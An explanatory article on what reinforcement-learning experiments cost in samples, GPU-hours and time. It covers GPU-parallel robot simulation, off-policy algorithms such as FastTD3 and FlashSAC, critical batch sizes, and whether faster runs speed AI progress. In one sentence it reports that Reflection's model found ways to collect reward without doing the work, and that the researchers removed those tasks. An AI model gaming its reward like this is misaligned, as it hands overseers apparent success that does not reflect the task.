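# Faster reinforcement-learning experiments and the pace of AI progress

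## What a reinforcement-learning experiment costs in samples, compute and time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. The program attempts the task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots to walk and, increasingly, to train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to solve mathematics and programming problems.

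Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and therefore a lot of computing. For some robot tasks, researchers have cut training time from days to minutes. Whether such speedups lead to faster research, and in turn faster AI progress, depends on what exactly became faster. Two examples, a robot and a language model, introduce most of the terms needed to discuss this.

### A robot that learns to walk

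In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. The *policy* is the function that learns to choose the robot's actions, in this case a neural network. Fifty times a second, it took in the robot's speed, its tilt, the state of its joints and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby, and it output a target position for each joint. The *environment* is everything else, including the robot's body, the ground and gravity, which here were all simulated by a physics simulator. The *reward* is the score, here the sum of nine terms. The main terms rewarded moving at the commanded speed, and others penalized straining the joints or knocking a knee against a step.

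A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at the task, here a simulated walk of up to 20 seconds that ends early if the robot crashes. In each round of training, 4,096 simulated robots took 24 steps each, about half a second of walking, which gave a *batch* of 98,304 steps. In the *update* that followed, the algorithm identified which actions had led to more reward than expected and adjusted the network's parameters to make those actions more likely. The robots then continued their walks under the new policy, so a full 20-second walk spanned about forty updates.

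After 1,500 rounds of training, the simulated robot climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real robot also went up and down stairs using the same policy, at a reduced top speed. The training took under 20 minutes on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing). The 1,500 rounds added up to 147 million time steps, which one robot would need to walk nonstop for 34 days to collect. Training took only minutes because thousands of simulated robots walked at once.

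### A language model that learns mathematics

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same loop to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Here the policy is the language model, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The environment consists of a question and a program that checks the answer. A rollout is one written solution, which could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or twice that late in training. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for following the required format, but not for the reasoning in between.

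For each update DeepSeek took 32 questions and had the model write 16 solutions to each, a batch of 512. The algorithm then compared the 16 solutions to the same question with one another:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one solution and A, its *advantage*, sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that solution. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about getting answers right from the 16 long solutions the GPUs generated.

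Over 10,400 updates, the model generated about 5.3 million solutions, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Training the walking robot took a third of a GPU-hour on a weaker chip. A sample for the robot is one step, a fiftieth of a second of walking, while a sample for the language model is usually a whole solution. Sample counts are therefore useful mainly for comparing experiments within the same field.

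The age of the samples also matters. Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts and then discards them. An *off-policy* algorithm also learns from the rollouts of older versions of the policy, often drawn from a large store of past experience. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) adds an *offline* case, in which the policy learns from a fixed dataset and gathers no new data.

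In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is not sharp. DeepSeek generated 8,192 solutions at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had already been updated fifteen times since generating them. The American company Reflection ran generation and learning at the same time when it trained its Beam model on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the run produced over 100 million rollouts, and the tokens that the policy learned from were on average five versions old. Using slightly stale data greatly reduces the time GPUs sit idle, but the policy then learns from the output of earlier versions of itself.

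### Four kinds of efficiency

People who call a training method "efficient" may mean any of four things.

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a method needs to reach a given score. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as getting the most out of every sample. *Throughput* is how much experience a system processes per second, regardless of what the policy learns from it. It depends on the method as well as the machine. On the same computer, *β-DQN* (2025) measured 870 frames per second for a standard algorithm and 234 for a more elaborate one. *Compute efficiency* is how little computation a method needs to reach a given score, measured in arithmetic operations or GPU-hours. These two measures can differ because an idle GPU still uses up GPU-hours. Forecasters multiply gains in compute efficiency by the growth in physical hardware and call the product effective compute. *Run time*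 is the clock time from starting a training run to having its result.

Simple arithmetic connects them. Run time is the number of samples needed divided by the throughput, and GPU-hours are run time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Take three invented methods that all reach the same score:

| Method | Samples needed | GPUs | Samples per hour | Run time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | 1 | 100,000 | 20 hours | 20 |
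| B | 20 million | 1 | 2 million | 10 hours | 10 |
| C | 40 million | 8 | 20 million | 2 hours | 16 |

A needs the fewest samples because it does a lot of computation on each one, which also makes it the slowest. B uses ten times as many samples as A but half the GPU-hours. C has ten times B's throughput but finishes only five times as fast because it needs twice as many samples, and it uses 60% more GPU-hours than B. Someone training a physical robot whose gears wear out would pick A. A student with a fixed cloud budget would pick B, and a team that cannot plan its next step until it has the result would pick C.

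Real methods also rank differently by samples and by time. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three well-known algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. The off-policy SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, generally needed fewer samples than PPO. But PPO often reached a strong score in less time because it drew on 2,048 environments in parallel. The comparison favors PPO somewhat, since SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their usual single-environment set-ups. The result therefore applies to the way people commonly use these algorithms, and doesn't show how SAC and TD-MPC2 would perform with thousands of environments.

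In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran both PPO and SAC in a massively parallel simulator. On ten robot-arm tasks, 200 million steps took PPO about 22 minutes and SAC about 12 hours, and PPO had a substantially higher success rate. SAC took longer because it performs many more updates for each sample it collects. When Joshi and colleagues cut its updates to match PPO's, SAC ran as fast as PPO but almost never succeeded.

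Methods that save samples often need more computation per sample. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave two methods the same 10 million steps, and the one that also had to learn and run a model of its environment took significantly longer to reach high scores. *REVO* (2026) studies training in which a small language model writes answers and a larger one grades them, and its method reuses every batch of answers for ten updates. It beat the standard method with 50 rounds of writing instead of 200, but each round took more than twice as long, so the run time fell only from 10 hours to 5.5.

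The size of an improvement depends on whether it is measured in updates, compute, samples or money. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training language models to research questions on the web, matched an earlier system's average score with 13.6 times fewer updates, about 13 times fewer GPU-hours and 6.8 times fewer rollouts. The cost fell about 17-fold, from over $30,000 to about $1,700. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to report every relevant budget. It warns that the number of updates alone is not enough, since some methods reuse old data heavily and others hardly at all.

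### What the runs are for

In an ordinary research run on a language model, *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information. The run made 100 updates, each using 16 questions with eight rollouts per question, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. It took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours.

Researchers usually need more than one such run to compare methods, tune settings and find faults. Rudin and colleagues tried from 128 to 16,384 robots with three batch sizes before settling on 4,096 robots, and they repeated each combination five times because runs differ by chance. Their early policies walked with odd habits, such as dragging a leg, so they adjusted the weights in the reward until the habits went away. Reflection's researchers read the rollouts after every round of experiments to see whether successes and failures came from the model or from broken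 tasks. They removed tasks where the model had found a way to collect reward without doing the work.

Developing a model takes far more computing than the run that produces the finished version. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used for Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% went to development, meaning searches for good settings, tests of single components and failed runs. In the reinforcement-learning stage, development took 91–93%, or at least ten GPU-hours for every GPU-hour in a final run.

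Commercial laboratories show a similar pattern, though the evidence is rougher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that are never released. Still, much cheaper or faster experiments would affect a large part of what these companies spend on research computing.

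Each experiment is part of a *research cycle*, in which a researcher has an idea, writes the code, waits for free GPUs, runs the experiment, studies the result and arrives at the next idea. The share of the cycle taken up by run time varies widely between projects.

### The argument in four premises

Rudin and colleagues already drew the hopeful conclusion in 2021. Shorter training, they wrote, lets researchers revise a set-up more often in the same period, and they expected it to speed up their field greatly. Stretched from walking robots to AI as a whole, the argument has four premises:

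1. Efficiency gains shorten runs.
2. Shorter runs shorten research cycles.
3. Shorter cycles yield more findings that hold at full scale.
4. More such findings speed up AI progress overall.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A team whose method becomes ten times as efficient may use the whole gain on a larger model or harder tasks, so its runs take as long as before. Cutting runs from eight hours to ten minutes hardly shortens the cycle if people spend the rest of the week writing code and interpreting results. Quick cycles may produce findings that are true of small models and simple simulators but not of the large systems that matter. And findings may hold at full scale while something else limits progress, such as the supply of chips for the next big training run.

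A premise can also hold only in part, so the size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists. If runs become fifty times shorter and research cycles only a fifth shorter, efficiency has sped up research, but by much less than a factor of fifty.

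## Running thousands of simulations at once on one GPU

Simulated robotics most clearly supports the first premise, that efficiency gains shorten runs. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of their walking robot on a single GPU, which a few years earlier would have taken a cluster of computers. Most of the early speedup came from moving the simulation onto the same GPU as the learning, and changes to the learning algorithms contributed only later.

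### How the work used to be divided

A CPU, the general-purpose chip of a computer, usually has at most a few dozen cores, each suited to running a long series of varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler units, which work best when they all carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Researchers ran popular physics engines such as MuJoCo on CPUs and their neural networks on GPUs.

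At each time step, the CPU cores advanced the physics and calculated the rewards and the observations, which are the policy's inputs. The computer copied these to the GPU, where the policy chose an action for each robot. It then copied the actions back to the CPU, which applied them to the simulated joints and began the next step. Rudin and colleagues note that such transfers can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing.

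CPUs also limited the number of robots researchers could simulate at once. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit for a 64-core processor at 128 environments, with one simulation per thread. To run more, researchers needed more machines and a network to connect them. OpenAI used 384 machines with a total of 6,144 CPU cores, plus eight GPUs, to train a robot hand to turn a cube. For a later hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, it used almost 30,000 cores, and the training took several months.

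Moving only the physics to the GPU gives a limited speedup if the CPU still computes the rewards and observations, because data then cross between the chips four times per step. The physical state goes to the CPU, the observations and rewards go to the GPU, the policy's actions go back to the CPU, and the resulting joint commands return to the GPU for the next physics step.

### What changes when everything stays on the GPU

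Isaac Gym, a simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, removed these crossings. It places all the robots in one large scene and keeps their states in tables in the GPU's memory, where one row might hold the position, orientation and velocity of one robot's body. The GPU applies the reward formula to every row at once. The policy reads its observations from the same memory and writes its actions there, so the CPU does little after set-up.

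A GPU can step thousands of simulated environments in hardly more time than one. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) measured this with a simulator of video streaming, in which the policy picks the picture quality for the next few seconds of video. A step of the GPU simulator took about 3.4 milliseconds for anything from one environment to 65,536, because launching the GPU's small programs took most of that time. With one environment, the GPU ran 285 steps per second, against 172,000 on a single CPU core. With 65,536 environments, it ran 19 million steps per second, 4.5 times as many as the whole 24-core CPU.

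However, all the copies have to follow the same instructions, which often means rewriting the simulator. The original streaming simulator calculated each download by stepping through a record of the network's speed until enough data had arrived, and some downloads took many more steps than others. He and Liu replaced this loop with a search of a precomputed table, and the search takes the same number of steps for every environment. They tested the new simulator against the old one on 12 combinations of network data and control rule, and the results matched in every episode.

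Programmers can also put the learning algorithm into the same GPU program. If a team writes the simulator, the algorithm and the experiment script in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run in parallel on GPUs, all three can run entirely on the GPU. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a four-legged robot on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4070 Ti. With 8,192 simulated copies of the robot, 250 million steps took about 11 minutes, including three minutes to compile the code. The trained robot then walked on concrete, grass and sand.

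The approach is also used for tasks that don't involve robots. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of mazes, games and visual control tasks written entirely in JAX.

### From a cluster to a single chip

Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Using one GPU and one CPU core, they took under 20 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to run. Their simulator's speed levelled off at about 60,000 frames per second with 750 humanoids.

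Liang and colleagues list two earlier projects that took less than 20 minutes. One taught a humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 CPU cores, and the other needed only 3.7 minutes on more than 8,000. Those humanoids had fewer joints and only had to walk, so the times are not strictly comparable. The main achievement of 2018 was using one GPU for work that had taken a cluster. This saved little time for a laboratory that already owned thousands of cores, but it made the task feasible for a student with one good graphics card.

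Liang's system still copied the physical state back to the CPU at every step. Isaac Gym removed that bottleneck. Using it on a newer GPU, the A100, Makoviychuk and colleagues needed 4 minutes to train a humanoid to run and 20 seconds to train a simpler four-legged "ant".

NVIDIA also repeated OpenAI's cube experiment in Isaac Gym. When it announced a preview of the simulator, it put the training time at about 10 hours on one A100, against close to 30 hours on OpenAI's cluster. The later paper gives better and more detailed figures. A policy without memory took about 1 hour to train, against OpenAI's 30, and a policy with memory, which turned the cube more reliably, took about 6 hours, against 17. The speedups were therefore about thirtyfold and threefold. Both figures are rough because the A100 is newer than OpenAI's GPUs, the physics engines differ, and OpenAI reported only one run of each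 kind.

Rudin and colleagues then applied Isaac Gym to a real robot. Their ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes, and the run on rough terrain described earlier took under 20. Earlier learned controllers for rough terrain took 12 to 120 hours to train. However, the 120-hour controller was more robust and coped well when the robot's map of the ground was wrong, a situation where the 20-minute policy was weak. Rudin and colleagues say they were aiming for a usable policy in record time, not the best possible one. Some of the apparent 360-fold speedup therefore reflects a more modest goal.

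Their experiments also show why researchers don't simply add robots until the GPU is full. As the number of robots increased, training time fell almost proportionally up to about 4,000 robots, and more slowly after that. If the batch stays the same size, adding robots also means collecting fewer consecutive steps from each one. When each robot contributed less than about half a second of walking per update, the sequences were too short for PPO to link actions to their rewards, and the policy got much worse. Larger batches avoid this problem but make training longer.

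### Why PPO came first

Most early users of GPU simulation chose PPO. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it discards each batch of data after training on it, but this matters much less when a GPU simulator can generate more data very quickly. PPO is also stable and easy to tune, and going from a hundred robots to several thousand mainly means collecting a wider batch.

Off-policy algorithms were harder to adapt. The two that matter most here, TD3 and SAC, train a second network called the *critic* alongside the policy. For a state s and an action a, the critic predicts Q(s, a), the total reward that should follow. The algorithm learns from stored steps by moving this prediction towards a target:

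target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the robot received, s′ is the state it reached, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. SAC's target also includes a bonus for varied actions. Because the target contains one of the critic's own predictions, a mistake about one state can spread to others, and many updates in a row can compound it.

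Off-policy algorithms usually perform many updates per stored step, which also takes a long time when the data arrive from thousands of robots. *Parallel Q-Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that 10,000 robots fill a typical store of a million steps in only 100 time steps. The algorithm then learns almost entirely from recent behaviour, much as PPO does, and may lose the advantage of reusing old data.

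Li and colleagues split the algorithm into three processes that run in parallel. One runs the simulated robots, a second trains the critic, and a third trains the policy. Each has its own copy of the networks it needs, and the copies synchronize from time to time. PPO cannot easily work this way because it has to learn from the latest policy's data. The processes share the same hardware, and on one GPU a large simulation can leave too little computing power for the two training processes. Li and colleagues therefore fixed how many updates each training process performs per simulation step and paused any process that got ahead. On six Isaac Gym tasks, their method learned faster than PPO and needed fewer samples.

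Running three coordinated processes is complicated, and few people adopted the method. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simpler program could do nearly the same job. It kept the parallel robots but went back to alternating between simulation and learning. Each update used a very large batch of 32,768 stored steps, with only two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 new steps. The critic also predicted a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average.

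FastTD3 learned a range of simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench in under 3 hours each on one A100. Earlier algorithms had failed at many of these tasks after 48 hours. HumanoidBench does not support GPU physics, so Seo and colleagues had to run its simulations as separate CPU processes. The gain came from running many environments at once and from an algorithm that could use the data.

A humanoid trained using FastTD3 with a reward that other researchers had tuned for PPO walked with abrupt arm movements, and Seo and colleagues had to strengthen the penalties to get a smooth gait. When they trained the robot using PPO with the new reward, it walked too slowly. A researcher who switches to a faster algorithm may therefore have to redo some of the reward design, although each attempt takes less time.

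### A humanoid in 15 minutes

Humanoids are harder to train than four-legged robots because they have more joints and fall over more easily. Policies for real robots also need *domain randomization*, varying friction, the robot's mass and other properties between simulated copies so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of physics. This makes the task harder to learn and had pushed training times for humanoids back up to several hours, offsetting part of the earlier speedup.

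In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues brought training time back down to 15 minutes in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, they trained policies to control all of a humanoid's joints, follow commanded speeds over rough ground and recover from pushes. They used FastTD3 and FastSAC, which applies FastTD3's ideas to SAC. They deployed policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

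An earlier version of FastSAC was unstable, and the team improved it through many small changes. They limited how randomly the robot could act while exploring, and based the range of each joint's commands on the joint's physical limits. They added layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. They also averaged the predictions of the algorithm's two critics. TD3 and SAC normally take the lower prediction, to avoid overestimating actions that the stored data hardly cover, but the average worked better with layer normalization.

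The reward was also simpler. Humanoid rewards often combine more than 20 terms, but this team used fewer than ten, including terms for following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and keeping the torso upright. The penalties started small and grew as the robots learned to stay on their feet. Having fewer terms means fewer weights to tune, which reduces the number of runs needed as well as the time per run.

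Under the same conditions, PPO learned much more slowly, and it had particular trouble when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds. But the 15-minute figure applies only to walking. The team used four larger GPUs and up to 16,384 environments to train the G1 to imitate human movements, including a dance of more than two minutes.

Two successors in 2026 took different approaches to the learning step. When Joshi and colleagues cut SAC's updates to match PPO's, it almost never succeeded. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made infrequent updates work by getting more out of each one. It performs two updates per 1,024 new steps, uses networks with 2.5 million parameters instead of the usual 0.2 to 0.5 million, and stores up to 10 million steps. Larger critics are more prone to compounding errors, so the algorithm also strictly limits the size of the networks' weights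 and internal signals.

In tests on more than 60 tasks, FlashSAC cut the time needed to train a humanoid to walk from hours with PPO to minutes. On simpler tasks, such as four-legged walking and moving objects with a gripper, it did about as well as PPO. Off-policy learning at this scale therefore seems to help mainly with robots that have many joints, where discarding data, as PPO does, is a greater disadvantage.

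*WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on FlashSAC but removes some of its safeguards. Bounding the weights helped when a few CPU simulations supplied the data, but limited the critic when thousands of simulated robots did. With abundant data, the second critic could also be dropped on some tasks. Learning more often from recent steps helped in both settings. On a task in which a G1 carries a box, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.4%. Training and deploying a walking G1 took 35 minutes on one A800 GPU, 36.4% less time than with FlashSAC. That is longer than the 15 minutes reported in December 2025, but the two teams used different chips and set-ups, so the figures do not show which algorithm is faster.

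### When learning becomes the slow part

Once simulation is fast enough, speeding it up further hardly shortens a training run. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for aircraft that fly close to the ground. The simulator reached 10,000 steps per second on a 16-core CPU and 19.5 million on an RTX 4090 with 16,384 environments. A PPO run of 150 million steps took just under five minutes, although the simulator could produce that many steps in about eight seconds at full speed. El Hariry and colleagues put simulation at under 10% of training time and found that network updates were the bottleneck, so even an infinitely fast simulator would save less than 30 seconds.

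He and Liu measured how this shift happens. They trained the same streaming policy with PPO on 4,096 environments, first with a simulator running in one CPU process and then with their GPU simulator. The policy ran and learned on the GPU in both cases. Their measurements give these times per step:

| | CPU simulator | GPU simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating | 9.9 microseconds | 1.1 microseconds |
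| Running and training the policy, and other work | 1.4 microseconds | 1.4 microseconds |
| Total | 11.3 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds |

If a new simulator is k times as fast as the old one, training as a whole speeds up by

(9.9 + 1.4) / (9.9/k + 1.4)

Here k is 9, so training becomes about 4.5 times as fast. The 1.4 microseconds remain however large k gets, so the speedup cannot exceed 11.3 / 1.4, or about eight. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to any process in which only one part gets faster.

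Even 4.5 overstates what a researcher would gain on this task. With 4,096 environments, the GPU version reached a certain score in two minutes and the CPU version took 7.5. But the CPU version learned faster with fewer environments, and with 256 it reached the same score in 2.25 minutes, so the two were nearly equal when each ran at its best tested setting. A GPU simulator saves the most time when the physics is slow to simulate on a CPU. Video streaming is unusually fast to simulate, at 172,000 steps per second on one core, whereas El Hariry and colleagues' aircraft simulation ran at only 589.

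Testing a finished policy differs from training one because it involves no learning. He and Liu tested a policy on 8,192 episodes in 0.53 seconds, compared with an estimated 220 seconds for the usual method of running one episode at a time on a CPU. This 415-fold speedup also makes experiments more precise, because the larger test can detect differences between policies that chance variation hides in the 500 or so episodes a CPU can run in reasonable time.

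The same pattern appears in robot navigation. In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained policies that steer a robot around obstacles. On an RTX 5090, most of their robots reached a 100% success rate in training in less than 30 seconds. Going from 64 to 1,024 environments made the simulator alone 3.9 to 8.2 times as fast, depending on the robot, but training throughput for one of the robots rose by a factor of only 1.69.

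Further gains then have to come from the learning step. FlashNav collects new data while the networks update, so neither process waits for the other. Seo and colleagues sped up FastTD3's training by as much as 70% with lower-precision arithmetic and compiled code. These improvements are useful but far smaller than the earlier hundredfold and thousandfold gains in simulation speed.

### Contacts, cameras and tasks without a fast simulator

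For other tasks, simulation is still the slow part, often because of contact. Whenever a foot meets the ground or a finger touches a cube, the physics engine has to detect the contact and work out the forces. Rudin and colleagues found that this took up a large part of their simulator's time. The simulation ran about twice as fast at the end of training as in the first minutes, when the robots were crowded together and kept falling over. To save time, the researchers let only the feet, shanks, knees and body of each robot collide with anything. A robot hand has to touch the objects it handles, so the designers of its simulation can leave out less contact. Even for walking, simulating rough ground often slowed training in the 15-minute humanoid recipe.

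Cameras slow training further because the computer has to draw a picture for every robot at every step. Wang and colleagues cite a camera-based navigation system that took 1.5 days to train on one GPU, even though it drew its images in large batches. FlashNav avoids drawing images by using distance sensors on a flat map, and it leaves leg movement to a separate controller. Its 30 seconds of training therefore cover only a small part of what a robot has to learn.

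Images also take up a lot of memory. Ten million stored observations of 100 numbers each take about 4 gigabytes. Ten million colour images of 64 by 64 pixels would take about 120 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24. An off-policy algorithm that learns from images must therefore store fewer steps or go back to copying data between chips.

Some simulators are fast partly because they use simpler physics. El Hariry and colleagues estimate how the ground changes an aircraft's lift with a short formula, because simulating the airflow would take far more computation. Naik and colleagues note that soft objects remain difficult to simulate well at any speed. In such cases researchers can have a fast experiment or a realistic one, and they need to test separately whether findings from the fast one hold in reality.

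Running the policy can also be the slow part. Kim and colleagues observe that as robot policies grow, running them to collect data takes more compute. Language models are the extreme case. DeepSeek used its GPUs to generate solutions and train the model on them, so a faster answer-checking program would have saved that run almost no time.

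## Larger batches: fewer steps at the price of more compute

A GPU that simulates thousands of robots at once also supplies far more experience for each update. Rudin and colleagues' robot learned to walk in only 1,500 updates, each using 98,304 time steps. In general, a larger batch reduces the number of updates a run needs but increases the total number of samples. As the batch grows, the number of extra samples needed to save a given amount of time is small at first but eventually becomes very large.

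### Why averaging helps, and why it stops helping

For each update, the algorithm estimates a *gradient*, which gives how much a small change to each of the network's parameters would improve the result. Single samples are misleading. For example, a robot may do well after a poor action because the ground ahead happened to be flat. Averaging over many samples cancels much of this luck. If the samples are independent, using a hundred times as many makes the typical error ten times smaller.

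When the gradient is noisy, part of every update goes in a random direction, so the algorithm has to make small changes to the parameters. Averaging over more samples makes the gradient more accurate and allows larger changes, so one update on 1,000 samples can improve the policy about as much as ten updates on 100 samples each. But once the average is close to the true gradient, more samples hardly change it. Even the true gradient only describes how performance changes near the current policy, so an update that is too large overshoots.

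McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. Let G be the true gradient, B the batch size and ε the *learning rate*, which sets how far an update moves the parameters. The average improvement from one update is then approximately

ε|G|² − ½ε²(c + n/B)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction, and the second is the loss from overshooting. Here c measures how sharply the objective curves along the gradient, and n measures the noise in a single sample's gradient, weighted by curvature. At the best learning rate, the improvement works out as

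(largest possible improvement) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = n/c

B_noise, the *gradient noise scale*, is the batch size at which an update achieves half the improvement of a noise-free one. Measuring curvature takes a lot of compute, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, the total variance of the single-sample gradients divided by |G|². The two versions are equal only if the objective curves equally in all directions, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

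### What the saved updates cost

The *critical batch size*, B_crit, plays the same role for a whole training run. Researchers find it by training to the same score with many batch sizes and fitting two formulas to the results:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S is the number of updates, which many papers call steps, and S_min is the number needed even with an enormous batch. E is the number of samples, and E_min is the number needed with a tiny batch. Since E is B times S, E_min equals S_min times B_crit.

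Suppose S_min is 10,000 and B_crit is 1,000, so that E_min is 10 million:

| Batch size | Updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 removes 82% of the updates and requires 1.8 times as many samples. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 removes only 45% of the remaining updates and requires 5.5 times as many samples. At the critical batch size, a run uses twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples. The run needs at least 10,000 updates at any batch size, and each update can start only after the previous one finishes.

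Fewer updates shorten a run only if each update takes about as long as before. To keep that time the same with a batch ten times larger, a team needs roughly ten times as many GPUs, or GPUs that were partly idle with the smaller batch.

### Atari, Dota and the growth of noise

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formulas on image recognition, language modelling and games, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. Across seven Atari video games, the critical batch size averaged between 400 and 8,000 frames, depending on the game. For one-against-one matches in Dota 2, a much more complex battle game, it was about 3 million frames. They could not do the full set of runs for five-against-five matches, but OpenAI's team was already using batches of over 8 million frames for those matches.

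The simple noise scale predicted the measured critical batch sizes only roughly. It was often too high for Atari, and for one-against-one Dota it was 300,000, a tenth of the measured value. Still, a single run is enough to estimate it, and it was usually within a factor of ten of the critical batch size, across tasks where that size varied by a factor of more than 100,000.

Dota's noise scale was about a thousand times that of Atari, but the number of updates needed to learn Dota was not much larger. McCandlish and colleagues took this as a hint that much of the extra computing for harder tasks can run in parallel. If so, a task that needs a thousand times the compute could take less than a thousand times as long.

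The critical batch size also grows during training. In one-against-one Dota, it was about 50,000 early on. As a policy improves, fewer obvious corrections remain and the true gradient shrinks, while the noise in individual samples stays about the same. The noise scale, which is the noise divided by the squared gradient, therefore rises. A batch size that wastes compute early in training may be too small later.

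Longer tasks are also noisier, because spreading one reward over more actions makes it harder to tell which of them produced it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the noise scale on two simulated control tasks in which the reward arrives only at the end. When they lengthened the rollouts from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 rollouts for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running two-legged "cheetah".

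### What later measurements changed

Most later tests come from *pre-training*, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. They support the idea that useful batch sizes have a limit, but not the claim that the noise scale reliably estimates it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from saved copies of two partly trained models, using several batch sizes for each copy, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that the noise scale's derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each parameter.

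Merrill and colleagues started a run with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical batch size rose during training. The resulting model was slightly better than the original and took 43% fewer updates. Model size had little effect on the critical batch size. Their 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models followed similar curves, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that it depends mainly on the amount of training data.

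The formulas can fail. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) held the learning rate constant, as many developers now do for most of pre-training. They found that larger batches needed more data to reach a modest score, as the formulas predict, but less data to reach a good one. In that setting, reaching a good score with a small batch can take both more steps and more data.

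For reinforcement learning of language models, the most useful test comes from the Chinese company Tencent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with eight solutions per question, always on the same hardware. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam. Reaching about 77% on two years of AIME problems took:

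| Questions per update | Updates | Solutions used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Batches of up to 1,024 questions needed no more solutions than smaller ones. Larger batches needed 1.6 times as many, and the runs became slower than with 128 questions per batch. The solution counts are approximate because the team tested the models only at intervals.

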